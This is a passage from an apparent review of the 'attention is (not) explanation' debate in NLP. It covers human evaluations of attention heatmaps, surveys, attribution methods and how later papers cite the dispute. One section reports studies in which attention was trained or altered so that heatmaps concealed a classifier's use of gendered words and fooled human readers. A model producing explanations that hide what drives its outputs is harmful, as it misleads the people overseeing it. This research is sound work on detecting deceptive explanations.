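Confirming a head's mechanism lets researchers predict how the model will behave on new texts if that head fails, but it doesn't show which words decided a particular answer, because other heads may have contributed. A heatmap highlights words for one answer and may be right about them even if nobody knows which heads carried the information. Rivière and Trott also found that a different head can do the same job when a model is trained with a new random seed, so researchers have to find and test the head again in each model.

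## Human judgements of attention heatmaps

Removal tests and ablation measure how a model behaves, but whether a heatmap is plausible depends on its readers. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that judging plausible explanations requires human evaluation, but they left that to future work. Jain and Wallace ran no human study either. Other researchers had begun such studies before the dispute, and more followed.

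### A physician rates passages from hospital records

Wiegreffe had co-written one of the earlier studies, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach et al., 2018), which presents a classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The classifier computes separate attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 codes, so every predicted code has its own heatmap. Its convolutional encoder covers about ten words at a time, so a large weight corresponds to a specific passage.

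For each of 100 randomly chosen codes, a physician read passages selected by four methods, which were not named. Each passage consisted of the four consecutive words that a method ranked highest, plus five words on either side. The physician picked every passage that adequately explained why the code was present, and could mark a passage as highly informative.

Three of the methods each explained a different classifier: the attention model, a convolutional network without attention, and a logistic regression on single words. The fourth used no classifier and picked the words most similar to the code's official description. The table gives the number of passages in each category and each classifier's F1 score over all codes.

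| How the method chose the passage | Informative | Highly informative | F1 score of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | 46 | 22 | 0.539 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 | none |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 | 0.272 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 | 0.419 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention identifies meaningful explanations. But matching passages to the code's description did about as well, and text matching cannot explain any model's prediction. They left out cases where no passage resembled the description, about 12 per cent of the test set, which gave text matching an advantage. Logistic regression was the least accurate classifier, yet the passages it selected were rated higher than the convolutional network's. With one rater and 100 codes, most of these differences in ratings could be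 due to chance.

The physician judged whether a passage supported the code, not whether the classifier had relied on it. For one code, systolic heart failure, the attention model's passage described a leaking heart valve, and the physician did not select it. The passage from logistic regression mentioned systolic dysfunction, and the physician marked it as highly informative. If the attention model did predict heart failure from the valve problem, its passage was a faithful explanation but got no credit in this evaluation.

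### Ratings of original and shuffled heatmaps

For both IMDb reviews and bAbI questions, Vashishth and colleagues took 100 texts with the model's own attention weights and, as a control, another 100 with the weights shuffled among the positions. They mixed the 200 texts and asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words in each were relevant to the model's prediction. Annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.84 on IMDb and 0.82 on bAbI. The percentages come in half points, which suggests that two people judged each text.

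The table gives totals calculated from their results, in per cent.

| Texts | Top three words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, model's own weights | 84 | 91 |
| IMDb, shuffled weights | 12 | 84 |
| bAbI, model's own weights | 98.5 | 98 |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22 | 24 |

People found most of the original heatmaps sensible and most of the shuffled ones senseless, so attention in these models is plausible by this measure. But the ratings do not measure how much the predictions depended on the weights. Somebody who had only the ratings would trust the heatmaps on both IMDb and bAbI, although with shuffled weights the model was still usually right on IMDb but usually wrong on bAbI.

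Shuffling sometimes gave relevant words the largest attention weights by chance. When this happened on bAbI, the model answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 19 per cent of the other shuffled ones. On IMDb the figures were 79 and 85 per cent, so the model did no better when the large weights fell on relevant words. These chance groups contain only about 22 and 12 texts, but the pattern fits the much larger effect that Vashishth and colleagues measured when they shuffled the weights on whole test sets of paired texts.

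A relevant word may also count against the prediction. One review calls a film great and adds that it is too bad there is no home video. The three words with the most attention were "great", "too" and "bad". All three are relevant to sentiment, but the shading does not show whether each one raised or lowered the score.

Mohankumar and colleagues had people evaluate their modified LSTMs, which keep the hidden states further apart. According to Bibal and colleagues, evaluators saw two heatmaps and chose the one that better explained the prediction overall, the one that was more complete (shading all the words the prediction required) and the one that was more correct (shading only important words). The evaluators preferred the modified model's heatmaps. However, they couldn't observe which words a model required, so they had to judge by the words a person would need.

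### Words that people mark and words they look at

Another approach is to have people produce their own heatmap, then compare it with the model's. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) published a crowdsourced dataset for this purpose in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying a text. According to Bibal and colleagues, the annotators agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Attention in bidirectional recurrent models matched their highlights fairly well, especially on words they agreed were important.

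When annotators mark different words, no single heatmap can match them all, which limits what comparing heatmaps with human judgements can show. Even if a heatmap does match the words people marked, that is not evidence that the model relied on those words.

Researchers can also use such marks to train attention. Zhong and colleagues (2019), for example, added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model's attention and attention that people supplied. Bibal and colleagues report that several methods of this kind made models more accurate. After such training, a match between attention and human marks mainly confirms that the penalty worked.

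Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to judge what matters. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared readers' eye movements with the attention of an LSTM, a convolutional network and XLNet, a pretrained transformer. According to Bibal and colleagues' summary, human and machine attention were more alike on easier tasks. The LSTM and the convolutional network performed worse the further their attention diverged from people's, but XLNet did not.

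*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) reports a similar comparison for sentiment classification. With a window of four words, attention and readers' gaze overlapped on about 50 per cent of the words on the ZuCo eye-tracking dataset and about 40 per cent on another, ETSA-II. Both overlaps were larger than that between attention and random values. Even a large overlap would be hard to interpret, because people also look longer at long, rare or difficult words, whether or not these affect their judgement of a film.

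### Heatmaps trained to hide the use of gender

Pruthi and colleagues tested how people respond to a heatmap that conceals which words a model uses. Their three BiLSTM classifiers labelled short biographies as those of physicians or surgeons, and all reached about 96 per cent accuracy with the help of gendered words. The first had ordinary attention, the second had adversarial attention of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, and the third was trained with a penalty for attending to words such as "she" and "Mr".

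Three graduate students who did not know about the research each saw 50 biographies from each model, with the prediction and the heatmap. The order of the models varied between students. For every biography, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated how far the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

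| Attention shown | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversarial | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised for gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |

The penalised model relied on gender, but no student suspected this for any biography. The students trusted its heatmaps almost as much as the ordinary ones, giving them an average rating of 2.67 compared with 3.00. With three students rating in whole numbers, that difference is a single point from one student. All three gave the adversarial heatmaps the lowest rating, because these usually put nearly all the attention on one uninformative word. People can therefore reject an absurd heatmap but still miss what a sensible-looking one hides.

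Pruthi and colleagues had told the students that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, and the "no" option was worded as having "no reason to suspect" gender, so "no" was a reasonable answer. The students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, which suggests that they all just checked whether a gendered word was shaded. The study shows that careful readers who believe a heatmap can reach a false conclusion about the model, but it does not measure how perceptive people are.

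The 66 per cent figure is hard to judge as right or wrong because Pruthi and colleagues did not establish which individual predictions depended on gender. A BiLSTM trained without the gendered words is nearly as accurate, so other words provide much of the evidence. The penalised heatmap shades words such as "medicine", which may well have contributed to the predictions. If they did, the heatmap misleads only by leaving the gendered words pale.

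The problem also affects other explanation methods. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered Grad-CAM explanations for a text classifier and found, in an experiment with 200 participants, that deceptive explanations can fool people.

Asking people to use an explanation is a more demanding test than asking whether they believe it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had crowdworkers study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The workers saw highlighted words during training but not in the test, where they had to predict the classifier's output on new reviews and edit reviews to lower its confidence. For a BERT classifier, popular kinds of highlighting did not help them lower its confidence further than they could without explanations. Because success in these tasks depends on how the model behaves,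 a persuasive but uninformative explanation would not improve the workers' results. A faithful explanation could still fail the test if people can't work out from single highlighted words how the model will respond to an edit.

### When a plausible explanation may be enough

A plausible explanation may be enough when a person can check the model's conclusion without knowing how the model reached it. Medical coding comes close to this, because the record determines whether a code is correct. A coder can read the passage shown with a suggested code and decide whether it supports the code. For this purpose, attention only has to find useful passages, and the physician's ratings are evidence that it does. They also suggest that text matching would often work just as well.

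Later research on medical coding gives this use some support. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) evaluates two ways of extracting supporting text for a predicted code and favours the one based on attention scores. But Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* that, with current explanation methods, a coding system still requires professional expertise even if it predicts codes more accurately than human coders.

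The coder also needs access to the rest of the record. In Mullenbach and colleagues' training data, the average discharge summary has 1,485 tokens, while a passage has 14 words. A passage that mentions suspected pneumonia supports the code well, but a later paragraph may rule the disease out. We can't tell from the ratings how often this happens, because the physician judged passages, not whole records.

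Shading can also help people skim long reviews or reports, where shading the wrong words does little harm. Developers can use heatmaps to decide what to test next, and surprising heatmaps are often the most useful for this. If a place name is shaded in a hateful post, the developer can replace it and see whether the prediction changes. The evidence about the name's effect comes from this test rather than from the heatmap.

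The bail system from the earlier example does not meet the condition. Court documents do not reveal whether a prisoner will offend again, so a judge cannot verify the forecast by reading the shaded words.

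## What the authors and later surveys agreed on

In December 2023, four years after the two papers, Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe gave their joint talk at the Big Picture Workshop. It is the closest the two sides have come to a common statement, but it has only one author from each paper. Byron Wallace and Yuval Pinter, who worked with them on the 2020 paper about extracted rationales, did not co-author it.

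### The joint talk

Jain and Wiegreffe list four points on which the papers of 2019 had agreed:

- Both teams wanted faithful explanations of single predictions.
- Both searches found adversarial attention, though with differing success.
- Whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset and the model.
- Different experiments, all of them valid, can lead to different views of how useful a model's internal values are.

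The reply had already admitted the point about adversarial attention. Jain concedes more in the point about datasets and models. He and Wallace had treated the Diabetes task as an exception to a rule, but in the talk he no longer claims a general rule. The last point is true, but shuffling the weights and training an adversary also test different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

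Their current conclusions are more cautious than either title. Faithfulness and plausibility are different criteria that researchers must evaluate separately. Attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation "under certain conditions", and no answer fits every case. They do not list the conditions there, but earlier in the talk they restate three requirements from the reply: the model needs attention to perform well, the attention is hard to manipulate, and the weights work in a model without context. Records of patients with diabetes come closest to meeting all three. The last requirement concerns how informative the words are, not whether the model used them, so the case for faithfulness depends on the other two.

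Jain and Wiegreffe add that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there is no ground truth, so researchers have to convince their audience that the properties they test for are meaningful. The criteria in both 2019 papers, which were consistency, exclusivity and necessity, rest on argument, and no experiment could have shown that they were the right ones. Jain and Wiegreffe also warn against careless analogies between machines and people. Attention is easy to compute and its heatmaps are "cognitively satisfying", which may explain their popularity but is not evidence that they are faithful.

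They are blunter about current models, writing that attention is "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", meaning explanations of single predictions. They connect this with a shift in researchers' interest toward tasks such as StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. The slides include no experiment on either. They probably mean that much of what determines the answer is not in the question, so highlighting the question's words reveals little. That reasoning doesn't cover tasks where the answer comes from a supplied document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later obtained useful attributions from attention on such tasks, though only after learning how much weight to give each attention head.

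Jain and Wiegreffe still think understanding attention is important, because the field now studies the mechanisms of general-purpose transformers. They cite findings that researchers can remove some heads, that others specialise in grammar or in linking a pronoun to its noun, and that attention promotes copying. They also cite Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), who found that attention to the key entities in a question predicts whether the model answers correctly. This predictor only has to correlate with errors, so it can be useful even if the attention weights do not explain the answer.

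### The survey of 2022

Bibal and colleagues, at the University of Louvain, did not work on either paper. Their survey includes only works that appeared after the two papers and explicitly relied on them, 28 in all. Of the 22 works for which they list an architecture, nine involve a transformer, so the survey mostly describes a debate about older models.

They sort the literature by what each work contributes: further arguments against attention, reasons why it fails, differences between tasks, criticism of the tests, human studies and proposed remedies. Earlier surveys that mention the debate form a separate group. Some of these works add to the evidence covered so far. For example, Thorne and colleagues (2019) found that LIME could explain an inference model well when the model's own attention could not.

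Bai and colleagues (2021) identified a cause of misplaced attention that they call combinatorial shortcuts. Suppose someone adds the meaningless tokens A, B and C to every document. They carry no information about the label, since every document contains them, yet the model may come to represent A much like "good" and B much like "bad", and attend to whichever suits the text. The choice of token then conveys the label, as the full stop and comma did in the earlier example of a private code. Their remedy gives each training text the weight

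$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ is the pattern of positions that attention selects. If half of all texts are positive but 90 per cent of those with a certain pattern are, a positive text with that pattern gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a negative one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After this reweighting the pattern alone no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from using it as a code.

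Both papers had accepted the correlation experiments, but the survey also describes a challenge to them. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods, found only slight agreement between any of them, and concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion. Their argument is sound, because disagreement with another method counts against attention only if the other method is right. The original experiments are still some evidence against attention, however, because gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with BiLSTM attention.

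Ju and colleagues (2021) side with the reply on exclusivity and argue that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", but they offer no new evidence. Liu and colleagues (2020) think the debate came too early, because researchers lacked good definitions and evaluations of explanations.

Bibal and colleagues see how to measure faithfulness as the main open question. Human judges cannot measure it, and researchers often use gradients or LIME as the ground truth, although these can also mislead. Nobody has established how faithful attention must be to count as an explanation. Results are also hard to compare because most studies test only one or two tasks that the researchers chose, with different word embeddings and architectures. Sarpong and Commey describe a later protocol that provides a ground truth, but only for a model's reliance on shortcuts that researchers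 have planted. The researchers add shortcut words to the training data, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

Bibal and colleagues recommend clearer concepts, a common experimental set-up, more work on effective attention, and supervised attention, which trains a model to attend to the words that people mark. They consider combining the last two among the most promising directions. People find the heatmaps from supervised attention easier to accept, but it is doubtful that supervision makes them more faithful. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to shift attention away from gendered words, and the models still used those words. Training attention towards the words people mark could likewise improve the heatmap without changing what the model relies on.

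### The case for attribution methods instead

Bastings and Filippova question whether the debate is worth having. They observe that the key papers of 2019 all address whether attention faithfully identifies the input words that matter most to a prediction, which is what attribution methods are designed to do. The implied user is generally a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They find it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation" once that goal and user are stated.

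Their main reason is that most attribution methods follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it. They find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Attention plays a larger part in translation than in text classification, but even in translation, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that attribution methods matched source words with their translations better than attention did.

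Bastings and Filippova also distinguish two quantities that an attribution method may report. A gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes with a word's embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding itself estimates what the word contributed:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t}f\cdot\mathbf{x}_t.$$

If a model's output is $2x_1+0.5x_2$, it is four times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But when $x_1$ is 0.1 and $x_2$ is 4, $x_1$ contributes 0.2 to the output and $x_2$ contributes 2. Jain and Wallace's gradient scores equal the absolute value of gradient times embedding, so these scores estimate the size of each word's contribution.

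Bastings and Filippova state several limits to the case for attribution methods. They endorse no particular method, acknowledge that some give unreliable results, and doubt that a list of scores for each word can fully explain a deep network's prediction. Sarpong and Commey also report a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. A developer who gives up attention therefore still has to choose among methods that disagree.

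Bibal and colleagues reply to Bastings and Filippova that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if it could also serve as an explanation, and that the debate has prompted work that makes attention more faithful. Neither point is a reason to doubt that attribution methods suit the stated purpose better. The results of Eggen and colleagues are a stronger answer, because weighting attention by its gradient gave scores about as good as SHAP's on film reviews. But that method is itself an attribution method that uses attention, and the raw weights did clearly worse. Bastings and Filippova have the stronger argument on the narrow question of which words mattered to a prediction.

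They regard the role of attention inside a model as a legitimate subject of research. They also accept that attention may help a different user with a different goal. Strout and colleagues (2019), for instance, found that people completed a task faster with supervised attention than with unsupervised or random attention.

### A study that did not test attention weights

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, reach the most sweeping verdict, but their experiment has little bearing on the dispute because the model they test has no attention mechanism. They ask whether attention helps people trust and predict a model on tasks where attention is faithful, and they test this with VGG-16, a convolutional network that labels photographs of birds. Their five "attention based explanations" are CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation, all attribution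 methods that produce a heatmap over the image.

They divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool into nine groups. One group saw only images and predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. Participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly. Those who saw heatmaps, from any of five methods, did no better than those who saw no explanation. Two of the three other methods led to significantly better results than the heatmaps. One measures the influence of concepts such as stripes, and the other shows how an image would have to change for the model to decide differently. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three other methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

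The results concern image heatmaps and the people who read them, though anyone who cites the paper for its title alone will take it for evidence about attention weights. If the results carry over to text, they count against some of the methods that Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention, because relevance propagation is among both the methods tested and the methods they prefer. The paper also measures whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, and a faithful explanation might fail that test because it is hard to read.

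### How recent papers cite the exchange

Researchers on different sides of the debate support two claims. Jain and Wiegreffe, Bibal and colleagues, and Bastings and Filippova all accept the first, that an explanation can convince people without being faithful. The second is that raw attention weights do not by themselves establish which words decided a prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the debate is unsettled but has clarified that attention is "at best a partial input-feature attribution". Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises both 2019 papers, including the reply's uniform baseline and trained adversaries, and finds no guarantee that attention will explain predictions on an arbitrary task. The older practice of reading attention weights as word importance has still survived. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning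 Models in Natural Language Processing*, list attention among the standard methods and say that the most heavily weighted word is regarded as contributing most.

People repeat other claims with fewer qualifications than the sources gave. The examples below include errors in both directions, but they do not show how common each error is.

Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, write that despite the controversy a "consensus remains" that attention maps provide at least an explanation of a model's inner workings. The reply took that position, but there was no consensus on it. Grimsley and colleagues deny it for causal explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves made the usefulness of attention depend on the task. The physicists' own experiment is better evidence than their citation. They retrained their classifier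 of simulated electron arrangements with the learned attention switched off, leaving only a fixed preference for nearby positions, and the version with learned attention did consistently better. This test closely resembles the reply's uniform baseline and shows that learned attention helps on their task.

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) also give a partly accurate account of the reply in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, a paper on predicting which laws apply to a court case. They correctly report that the reply distinguished several meanings of explanation and defended attention as one explanation among others. But they leave out its experiments, and they write that Wiegreffe and Pinter "rebutted" the earlier work, which is too strong for a reply that accepted the weak correlations and trained adversaries of its own.

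Their model nevertheless avoids the problem that did most damage to the heatmaps of 2019. It encodes each sentence of a case separately and then computes, for each law,

$$\mathbf{c}=\sum_j\alpha_j\mathbf{x}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ depends on sentence $j$ and on no other. A weight on a sentence therefore really is a weight on that sentence, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Pawar and colleagues also test their explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking how the predictions change, which supports their use of attention better than an appeal to the reply could.

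*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also overstates the critics' results. It says Jain and Wallace established that different attention patterns can carry out the same computation, but they showed only that different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, mostly in BiLSTM classifiers and with clear exceptions. It also says Serrano and Smith removed tokens, and that removing those with high attention often had minimal impact. They instead erased attention weights and left the text intact, and erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one.

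*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026), on models that take both images and text, repeats the claim that attention weights can be redistributed without significantly changing the output. The 2019 experiments on classifiers are not enough to support this as a general claim about such models. When Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights in a translation model, which also generates text from a separate input, its output became almost worthless.

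*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) says that attention visualisation has proved unreliable in many contexts, and cites only the two critical papers of 2019 for this. It exempts models trained with a penalty that keeps attention local, because their learned attention contributes directly to the prediction, leaving "no gap between explanation and mechanism". That reasoning would also apply to the BiLSTM that scored the film review, yet shuffling its attention weights hardly changed the score.
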